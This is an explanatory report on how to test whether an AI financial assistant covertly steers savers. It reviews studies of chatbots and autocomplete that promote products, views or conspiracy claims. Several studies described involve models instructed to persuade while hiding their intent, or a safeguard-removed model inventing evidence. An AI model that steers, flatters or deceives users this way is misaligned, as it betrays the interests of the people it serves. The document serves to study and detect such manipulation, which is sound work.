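Each step has its own screen, and savers can't go back to change an answer. If a saver answers the first question by saying that the assistant kept bringing up the risky fund, they noticed this without a hint. Whoever scores the written answers shouldn't know which assistant each saver talked to, because it is easy to read suspicion into a vague complaint.

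Researchers often ask the third question only of people who said yes to the second, but asking everyone is better. Suppose 60% of the steered savers who said no then guess the risky fund, compared with 45% of those who said no after talking to the neutral assistant. Some steered savers may have noticed the steering without being sure enough to report it. Others may have guessed the fund they chose themselves, so the evaluator should check whether the gap remains among savers who made the same choice.

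The fourth question is separate because people can notice a bias and still think it didn't affect them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 Americans write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a thousand of them used a writing assistant that favoured one side. When the assistant argued against the writer's own view, 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, but only about 20% thought it had influenced their argument. When it shared their view, 10% noticed the imbalance and 34% reported an influence. Writers who disagreed with the assistant may have been partly right to report less influence, since they accepted fewer of its suggestions.

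### Subtracting the false alarms

Say two banks each have an assistant that promotes the risky fund, and both test whether savers notice. These numbers are invented:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Steered savers who report steering | 40% | 25% |
| Savers with a neutral assistant who report steering | 35% | 5% |
| Difference | 5 points | 20 points |
| Estimated share of steered savers who really noticed | 8% | 21% |

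Far more of Bank B's savers noticed the assistant's influence, even though only 25% reported it, compared with 40% at Bank A. Bank A's figure is misleading because 35% also reported steering when there wasn't any, perhaps because its evaluator asked whether the assistant was "trying to sell you something".

The last row comes from a standard correction for guessing:

share who noticed = (share reporting steering − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

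The division is necessary because savers who really noticed would have said yes anyway, so only the others can raise a false alarm. For Bank A, this gives 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%. The formula assumes that steered savers who noticed nothing say yes as often as savers with the neutral assistant, which is only roughly true because a pushy conversation could make people suspicious for the wrong reasons. With 200 savers in each group, Bank A's true difference could be anything from about −4 to 14 points, so the bank has no good evidence that anyone noticed.

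### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether shoppers notice when a chatbot promotes certain products. In the study, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored", so these books suited readers no better than the others on average, and someone picking at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

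One group used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. Participants could then keep their book or take $1. Finally, the researchers told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the $1.

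| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change in keeping it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
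| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

The persuasion clearly worked, and the results didn't differ significantly between the five models. For detection, participants who reported no bias scored 0, and everyone else's score was the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. The detection score is therefore not the share of people who noticed something.

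Every group had sponsored books, so the experiments could not measure the false-alarm rate directly. The closest substitute is the 10.7% of people who reported bias in the chatbot with neutral descriptions. On average, 38% of the books these people named were sponsored, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If all of their reports were false alarms, about 13% of people actually noticed the persuasion when the chatbot wasn't told to hide it, and about 4% when it was. The true shares may be a little higher, because the sponsored book always came first and some of the reports were probably genuine. False alarms may also have been unusually common, because everyone had agreed beforehand to take part in studies involving deception.

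Asking users which books the chatbot favoured was more informative than asking whether it was biased. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 4 percentage points more people reported bias than with neutral descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance. But 68% of the books they named were sponsored, so many of them had noticed real favouritism.

People in the labelled group had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books were marked "Sponsored". Yet 60% said they hadn't noticed any bias. Some may have overlooked the labels, but others probably saw them and didn't think of advertising as bias. An evaluator should include a group like this, in which the steering is obvious, to check the wording of the question. If most of its members answer no, the question isn't measuring whether people noticed the steering.

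The labels made no significant difference to what people chose, but that doesn't prove they are useless. After allowing for the number of comparisons, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 15 percentage points to an increase of 4. The labelled group also took part two weeks later than the comparison group, so the comparison wasn't properly randomised.

The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intent, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as chance would predict. So few people may have noticed because much of the persuasion was in how the chatbot described the other books. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, since shoppers can easily spot gushing praise but can't see how much better the other books would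 have sounded from an impartial assistant.

About a third of people in each group kept their book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence that the chatbot produced genuine conviction. People seem to have liked the books it steered them to about as much as others liked theirs. However, the chatbot recommended from the five closest matches to each request, so the alternatives were often similar. A reader steered from one good thriller to another loses little, far less than the saver would lose if steered into an unsuitable fund.

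Few participants changed their choice after the debriefing. In the group the chatbot persuaded without sponsorship labels, 26 of the roughly 150 who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and 5 switched from the dollar to the book. The drop in people keeping their book was just as large in the labelled group, although they could already see which books were sponsored. They may have been reacting to the news that the study was about manipulation, not to anything they learned about the book. Participants also couldn't swap their book for a different one, so their second choice doesn't show what they would have picked without the chatbot.

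### Noticing the steering and following it anyway

An earlier experiment found a much higher detection rate. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in the UK discuss two Haruki Murakami novels with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that subtly favoured one of the books. Participants could then earn £2 by correctly saying both whether the chatbot had tried to influence them and towards which book. About 61% noticed the steering, and 96% of these named the right book.

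These results don't show that shoppers became worse at spotting persuasion between 2024 and 2026. People had only two books to keep track of and a reason to think hard about the answer, and the instructions had told them that the chatbot worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. There was also no unsteered group, so an unknown share of the 61% would have said yes to any chatbot.

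Werner and colleagues also found that the steering still influenced people who noticed it. Reversing its direction changed the share choosing a given book by about 45 percentage points among people who hadn't noticed the steering and about 30 points among those who had. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance, but even the smaller one is large.

If users who noticed the steering were swayed less, that doesn't show that noticing protected them, because they weren't randomly assigned to notice. They may have been more sceptical to begin with. Noticing may also be a result of resisting, since someone who already wanted a different book from the one the chatbot was promoting is more likely to find it pushy. To measure the effect of awareness, the evaluator has to tell a randomly chosen group of users about the steering.

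### Biased autocomplete

People who ask a chatbot for advice know they are getting it, but autocomplete is less conspicuous because it offers to finish a sentence the writer has already started. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments on autocomplete in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both.

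In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, each about 24 words long, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing. People who saw the suggestions had attitudes almost half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect.

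The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. These people chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the others from the start. But if they were like the writers in the study by Jakesch and colleagues, who accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the model, they probably began further from its position than average. That would make it harder to attribute the shift to their initial views.

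For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. Their attitudes moved towards the model's position, while those of the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others right after they finished, but neither reduced the shift. This is stronger evidence than the Murakami experiment's comparison of people who did and didn't notice the steering, because here the researchers decided who would know about the bias.

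Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of those who saw suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". They may not all have missed the bias, because the question combines reasonableness with balance. An argument that the death penalty violates the American constitution is reasonable, and someone who thinks so may agree with the whole phrase without considering whether the suggestions were balanced. We would also need to know how many people say the same of a balanced assistant. If 80% did, most of the answers behind the 75% figure would tell us little about whether people can spot a bias.

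The list's weaker effect suggests that people weren't responding only to the content of the arguments. The suggestions could still have informed them, because a reader can skim a list, whereas a suggestion appears just when the writer is wondering what to say next.

### Why writers felt in control

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant. They played back a recording of each session, paused it whenever a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking. Many had stopped working out what they wanted to say and started judging whether they agreed with the suggestion.

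Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One said the assistant hadn't influenced them, since they had chosen not to use some of its suggestions. But participants could only choose among the ideas the assistant offered. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions instead, reasoning that they weren't wrong. People who rejected a suggestion sometimes went on to argue against it, so they still wrote about a topic the assistant had picked.

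The researchers also analysed records of 1,291 earlier writing sessions. People who saw at least one suggestion about a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words, excluding any suggested text they had accepted. Part of this link probably exists because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. The comparison between groups is better evidence because the assistants were assigned at random. Writers with a critical assistant spent more of their essays on subjects like addiction and bullying than people who wrote alone.

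Similarly, the saver can ask any question and pick either fund, but the assistant selects which facts to bring up. Feeling in control is therefore weak evidence that the assistant didn't steer them.

While watching the replay in their interviews, some writers recognised that they had drifted from what they meant to say. An evaluator could improve awareness tests in a similar way, by showing savers their transcripts and asking at which points their view changed. Reviewing a transcript may itself lead savers to suspect influence, so those who talked to the neutral assistant should review theirs too.

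### Why people misreport their own reasons

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people are bad at identifying what influences them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

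In another of their experiments, people memorised pairs of words. For some, the list included "ocean" and "moon", which the researchers expected to make them name Tide when later asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of people giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% on average. People who named Tide explained that it was well known, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour mostly rely on general ideas about what would cause it, rather than looking inward. In support of this, outsiders who only heard a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as the people who had taken part. A saver who says they chose the risky fund for its returns may likewise be relying on a general idea of what makes a sensible reason to choose a fund.

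Critics have objected to both the method and the conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that each participant saw only one version of the situation, while the researchers could compare many people across versions. The researchers could therefore see an effect that no individual participant could. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers' denials may have been true. If the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the last pair they looked at, their choice depended directly on the viewing order and only indirectly on position.

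These are good objections to the claim that people have no access to their own reasoning, but they don't make the awareness question a reliable test. A saver also experiences only one conversation and can't observe what they would have chosen after a different one. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report fairly accurately on what they are attending to at the moment and much less accurately on why they did something earlier. An evaluator could therefore ask some savers to think aloud while they chat, though this may change how they respond to the assistant.

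Experiments on choice blindness show that people will explain choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught no more than about a quarter of these switches. Some who missed a switch praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

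In 2018, Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues did the same with political opinions. They secretly changed some of participants' survey answers to the opposite position. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their views had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for "their" position.

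Some participants may have noticed the switches between faces but been too polite to contradict the experimenter, which could explain some of the missed switches. Politeness fits the political experiments less well, because participants were willing to correct half of the changes, and it doesn't explain why someone would still hold a different view a week later. Participants may also have forgotten their original answers. That would be a failure of memory rather than of insight into their reasons, but their reports would be no more reliable.

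The danger is that the assistant says "since you're comfortable with some risk" to a saver who never said so, and then asks why they feel that way. The evaluator should search the transcripts for statements like this, check them against the saver's earlier answers, and record how often savers object.

### Learning without noticing

A user who doesn't notice an influence hasn't necessarily been manipulated, because people also learn much without noticing. Most of us know the capital of France without remembering who told us. A saver might learn the risky fund's true record from the assistant, feel as if they had always known it, and honestly say the conversation had no effect on them. People can also recognise manipulation and still give in, like the daughter who cancelled her trip to New York.

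| | Saver notices the influence | Saver doesn't notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The assistant corrects a mistake about the fund's record, and the saver remembers the correction | The saver picks up the correct record and thinks they knew it already |
| Manipulation | The assistant shames the saver, who resents it but switches funds | The assistant talks up the risky fund to meet a sales target, and the saver takes this for impartial advice |

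So unawareness is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, and a bank can't clear its assistant by showing that most savers saw what it was doing. A low detection rate is most worrying when savers miss the assistant's aim. They don't need to remember where they learned each fact, but they need to know about a sales target to decide how far to trust the advice. The evaluator should therefore also ask savers, "Whose interests was the assistant serving?", and again compare their answers with those of savers who talked to the neutral version.

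## Testing again after a delay

Savers remember the assistant's arguments clearly right after a chat, but a pension decision will affect them for much longer. The evaluator should therefore interview them again a few weeks later. This delayed-recall test shows whether the shift has lasted and what savers remember about how it happened.

### What to ask weeks later

The interview covers four things, and a saver may remember one of them while forgetting the others:

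1. Present view: "Which fund would you choose today?", followed by the same questions about beliefs and weights as before.
2. Reasons: "Why would you choose that fund?"
3. Earlier view: "Which fund did you prefer before you talked to the assistant, and how strongly?"
4. Source of each reason: "Where did you first come across this?"

The order matters because savers who have just stated their earlier preference may feel bound to it, and reminding people where they heard a claim can change how much they believe it.

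The evaluator checks the answers against the transcript and the fund's record, since a saver may accurately remember a false claim. Another saver may give a reason that never came up in the chat. They may have worked it out since, or made it up on the spot, as people in the choice-blindness experiments did when explaining choices they had never made. When asking about sources, the evaluator should include a few reasons that nobody mentioned, because some savers will falsely remember them.

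The comparison groups need the same interview, since a fall in share prices would make everyone more cautious. The evaluator should also ask who has bought the fund in the meantime, because people tend to look for reasons to approve of what they have invested in.

| | Saver can give the reasons | Saver has forgotten the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Shift lasted | Suggests informing if the reasons are true and relevant, though a memorable lie has the same result | Suggests that the saver kept a conclusion and forgot the evidence, or that something other than reasons moved them, such as shame |
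| Shift faded | Suggests that the saver no longer finds the reasons convincing, or that the pressure of the moment did most of the work | Suggests that the conversation left only a passing impression, whether or not it was fair |

None of these combinations proves manipulation or rules it out. A shift that fades can still do lasting damage. If the saver signed the transfer forms on the day of the chat, changing their mind a month later won't recover the fees.

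### People misremember what they used to think

Two experiments from the 1970s, both described by Nisbett and Wilson, suggest that asking savers after the chat what they used to think would be a very unreliable substitute for questioning them beforehand.

In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write an essay against their own opinion. People who feel they freely chose to do this tend to move towards the position they argued for, and these participants did. The researchers then asked what their opinion had been a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately, but the essay writers said they had held the same opinion then as they did after writing.

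George Goethals and Richard Reckman's 1973 experiment is closer to the saver's case because it involved a conversation. They recorded high school students' opinions on 30 issues, including busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who secretly worked for the researchers and brought persuasive arguments for the other side. Students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it turned against it.

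The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers. The control group recalled theirs very accurately, but the persuaded students remembered their old views as close to their new ones. Former supporters of busing even remembered being more opposed to it than former opponents did. No student said that the discussion had changed their position.

The students probably made this mistake because they couldn't retrieve their old opinions and guessed them from their present ones. That is usually a good guess, because most opinions change slowly, but it fails for people who have just changed their minds. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, connects the mistake with self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their attitudes from present cues, such as what they have just said or done. Embarrassment at having been persuaded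 by a classmate is a less likely explanation, because the researchers had reminded the students that they still had the original answers and would check.

Suppose a saver rated the risky fund 30 out of 100 before the conversation and rates it 70 three weeks later, but remembers the first rating as 60. An evaluator who relied on the saver's memory would report a shift of 10 points instead of 40. To avoid this error, the evaluator has to record the saver's answers before the conversation.

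We can't rely on savers to complain if they misremember their earlier preferences, because someone who believes they have always been comfortable with risk has no reason to wonder whether the assistant made them so. Misremembering doesn't show that the influence was unfair, however, since Goethals and Reckman's students may have heard good arguments.

### Forgetting where an idea came from

People also forget which ideas were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people suggested solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each suggestion, using a chatbot for both steps, one step or neither. A week later, they saw 60 sentences, 20 of them new to them, and said whether they or the AI had come up with each idea.

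Memory was worst when people had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. If the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than for work the participant had done alone. For example, someone who named the source correctly for 95% of their solo work (odds of 19 to 1) would do so for only about half of this mixed work (odds of about 1 to 1). Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

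This experiment tested memory, not persuasion, but many conversations with the saver's assistant will have the same mixture. The assistant mentions that retirement is twenty years away, and the saver says this leaves time to recover from a bad year. A week later, the saver may think the whole argument was their own.

Forgetting a source matters most when the person had good reason to distrust it. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people articles attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. For example, an article about atomic submarines supposedly came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. At first, people moved more towards the article's position if they thought the source was trustworthy. Four weeks later, this difference had disappeared, partly because the articles attributed to untrustworthy sources had become more persuasive.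 Psychologists call such a delayed increase the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people stop connecting the message with their reason for doubting it. In support of this, Herbert Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. Because such a reminder can change a person's view, the evaluator should ask for the saver's present view before asking where it came from.

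The sleeper effect has proved hard to reproduce. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald failed to find it in a series of experiments in 1974 and asked whether it was time to abandon the idea. In 1988, Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues obtained it reliably, but only when participants paid attention to the main arguments, learned afterwards that the source was unreliable, and immediately rated its trustworthiness. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín's 2004 review also found that persuasion grew over time mainly when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong impression at first.

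The effect is probably real but uncommon. A saver who is impressed by the assistant and only afterwards hears about its commission would nearly meet the conditions for it. They might reject the advice the same day and follow it a month later. A bank that tested savers only on the first day would see no influence.

### Why forgotten reasons don't prove manipulation

People often form a sound opinion and then forget the evidence for it. For example, someone may avoid a restaurant long after forgetting what they ate there. So if a user's preference is still changed after the delay but they can't remember why, that doesn't by itself show that the AI manipulated them.

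The political scientist Milton Lodge and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of how voters judge candidates, called online processing ("online" here means "at the time"). The theory holds that people keep a running tally for each candidate. Each new fact moves the tally up or down, and people can forget the fact but keep the tally. In 1995, Lodge, Marco Steenbergen and Shawn Brau had people read about two candidates' policies and interviewed them up to a month later. Participants had forgotten most of what they had read, but their opinions of the candidates still reflected it.

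Users can forget their reasons for a choice even when they were fairly informed, which is a strong objection to using recall as a test of manipulation. A saver who carefully weighed a risky fund's record in March may remember in April only that the fund seemed the better choice. An evaluator who counted every forgotten reason against the assistant would fail fair assistants along with unfair ones.

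A comparison group that learned the same facts from a text helps show how much forgetting is normal. Suppose the shift in preferences lasts equally well in both groups. If 40% of readers and 38% of the assistant's users can still give a relevant reason, the users' forgetting is normal. If only 15% of the users can, the assistant may have persuaded people with something other than the facts. The evaluator should compare everyone in each group, not just those whose shift lasted, because people who stay persuaded by a text may differ from those who stay persuaded by a chat.

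The answer is only partial because flattery and shame can also change the tally, and facts may be harder to find in long replies than on a page of text. It also helps to show savers the forgotten reasons at the end of the interview, together with the fund's record, and ask whether they still find those reasons convincing. People who forgot good evidence should mostly accept it again. If they can't see why the reasons would have persuaded anyone, something else probably changed their minds.

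In a 2026 experiment on common misconceptions about psychology, Corbett and Tangen compared a personalised AI conversation with a textbook explanation. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026). The personalised conversation initially corrected more misconceptions. Two months later, people in both groups still held fewer misconceptions than people who had had a neutral AI conversation.

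Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a difference between groups can change over time because either group moved. Suppose a chat moves one group of savers' answers by 20 points and a text moves another group's by 12, but the gap is gone two months later. The chat's effect may have faded to 12, or the text's effect may have grown to 20 as readers kept thinking about it. The evaluator should therefore report how each group's answers changed as well as the gap between them.

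### How long AI-induced shifts last

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of a lasting effect. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it tailored to what they had said. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%. The effect was still there when the researchers questioned participants in the first of two experiments again after ten days and two months. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data covering 2,044 people in the main analyses, which left the estimate at about 20%.

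Shifts in political attitudes seem to fade faster. In the large 2025 study of what makes conversational AI persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the longest follow-up so far, for which participants were contacted again in September 2026. For the political issues, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment about giving to charity, neither the AI system nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

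The difference between conspiracy beliefs and political attitudes may come from what people hear afterwards. Someone who learns that a conspiracy theory conflicts with the evidence may rarely think about it again, while someone who changes their mind about a government policy will keep hearing arguments on both sides. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models, scales and delays. If it is right, the saver's beliefs about the fund's record might last longer than their new taste for risk.

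According to the longest follow-up study, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain by careless answers or by people saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it can't show how much of the 11 points that disappeared came from such answers and how much was a real change of mind that wore off.

They also note that the AI systems kept 14% of their effect and human persuaders 5%. They might have expected the AI systems' effect to fade faster, because long, fast replies could leave people less time to think. But judging by the reported ranges, the AI systems could have kept from about 3% to 26% of their effect, and human persuaders from nothing to 26%, so we can't tell whose influence fades faster.

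Every delayed test also loses participants. If savers who regret buying the risky fund ignore the evaluator's emails, the shift will seem to last better than it did. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) shows one way to handle this. In October 2025, 872 people who had believed a conspiracy theory about the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk took a follow-up survey. Some had earlier discussed the theory with an AI system that argued against it. The researchers calculated the effect on general conspiracy beliefs under the most and least favourable assumptions about who had failed to return. They found a reduction of between 1.1 and 5.7 points, but the range included zero after they allowed for sampling error. They had not asked these questions before the conversation, so they had no earlier answers to use for the missing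 participants.

Almost none of this research measures what people remember. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that studies almost exclusively measure outcomes such as attitude change, not the psychological processes behind them. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which people discussed the same topic with an AI system over four weeks, notes that studies often measure only the immediate shift after a single conversation. It is very hard to find experiments in which researchers ask people, weeks after talking to an AI system, why they changed their minds or what they used to think. An evaluator who ran one for the saver's assistant would have few earlier results to compare it with.

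### The moral-judgement chatbot study

Even a simple repeated rating can mislead, as an April 2026 study illustrates. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change the rating for four of the acts without saying so, and for the other four it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts once more.

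The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The table shows average ratings for the 26 people who had acts of both kinds and completed the follow-up. The last column is a calculation that is not in the study.

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later | Expected after two weeks by chance drift alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 6.86 |
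| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 3.85 |
| Unrelated chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 | 5.40 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot wanted and stayed there, while those in the control condition barely changed. But the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings drift that way on their own. People's answers vary from day to day. Someone who rates an act 8 may usually think of it as a 7 and be in a severe mood, so their next rating will probably be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Its expected size is:

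expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

Here r is the correlation between ratings of the same act on two occasions when nobody has tried to change them. The last column assumes an r of 0.7 and an average rating of 5.40. On those assumptions, the high ratings would have fallen slightly further without persuasion than they did with it. The low ratings rose by 1.48, and chance drift would account for 0.66 of that. Chance drift would account for the whole rise only if r were about 0.33, which would mean that people's moral ratings were very unstable. The shift towards strictness therefore looks at least partly real, though the evidence comes from only 26 people.

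The flat average in the control condition doesn't rule out this drift. That condition included both high and low first ratings, so falls and rises cancelled out. The researchers' "persuasion index" doesn't rule it out either. For acts the chatbot argued about, the index counts any move towards the middle as a success. For the other acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so the drift largely disappears from the average.

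Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule out regression to the mean. They split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below, to give each persuaded group a fair comparison. Right after the conversations, only the persuaded groups' ratings had moved. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although people can easily repeat a rating they gave five minutes earlier, so the control ratings were unlikely to drift much.

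The two-week result is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the persuaded ratings stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if the control ratings were falling towards the persuaded ones, the gap that the chatbot had opened was shrinking. The lasting effect is the gap that remained after two weeks, which the researchers don't report.

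Other claims in the paper go further than the data. According to the abstract, the effect increased over the two weeks, but the change after the first day was nowhere near statistically significant in either direction. The researchers also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot and still know that it is trying to change their minds, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought it was. The unrelated chats are also a poor comparison, because thinking about an act for five minutes might soften an extreme rating whatever the chatbot says.

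The same problem arises when an evaluator recruits only very cautious savers to see whether the assistant makes them bolder. Some of them will have been more cautious than usual on the day of the first test, so their measured weight on safety will fall by the later test even if they never use the assistant. The evaluator should therefore select the comparison group in the same way and compare the two groups over the whole period.

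Choosing the direction of persuasion at random also avoids the problem. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences. Chance drift would affect both groups equally, so it can't explain a difference between them. Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group, and 0.98 lower on consequence-based thinking. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

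This is much better evidence that a chatbot can shift moral judgements for at least two weeks. Lyu and colleagues also say that participants had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their verdicts and forgotten the arguments. Asking them to explain a few of their answers, and adding some dilemmas they had never discussed, would have helped distinguish internalised arguments from remembered verdicts.

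## Revealing the assistant's aim and asking again

A shift that lasts for weeks may still depend on something the saver doesn't know, such as the bank's commission on the risky fund. The disclosure test tells savers what they were missing and asks them to choose again. Their choice should hold if it rests on good reasons and weaken if it depended on concealment. For example, a saver who switched because retirement is twenty years away still has that reason after learning about the commission.

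### Aims, falsehoods and omissions

Debriefings often combine three interventions that test different things:

| What the evaluator does | Example | What a changed choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the aim | "The bank told this assistant to promote the risky fund." | The saver relied on the assistant being impartial |
| Corrects false claims | "The risky fund lost money in six of the past ten years, not three." | The saver relied on a false belief |
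| Supplies the missing arguments | "The risky fund also charges higher fees, which the assistant didn't mention." | The saver relied on a one-sided selection of facts |

A saver who hears only about the aim may still believe the lie that the fund had three losing years, and keep their choice because of it. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the choice was based on good reasons. If the saver hears everything at once and changes their mind, the evaluator can't tell which part caused the change.

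To separate the effects of the three interventions, the evaluator can randomly assign which one each saver gets first, ask the saver to choose again, and then provide the other two. Comparing these new choices shows what each intervention does by itself, and every saver still gets the full information.

### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. A language model then argued for or against the theory. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when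 it argued against it.

Participants who had heard the case for the theory then read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood this. Next, they talked to a fresh copy of the model, which had the earlier transcript and rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

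This was a good outcome for the participants, since an automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. But if the correction had only removed the effect of the first conversation, belief would have returned to its starting level. It fell below that level, which suggests that the correction was itself persuasive. In the first experiment, a single conversation against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points among people who had not been misled. If the rebuttal was equally persuasive, it alone accounts for about 12 of the 19 points. The rest could come from learning about the deception, from resentment, or from the rebuttal addressing the claims that had persuaded people. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who got the disclosure also got the rebuttal.

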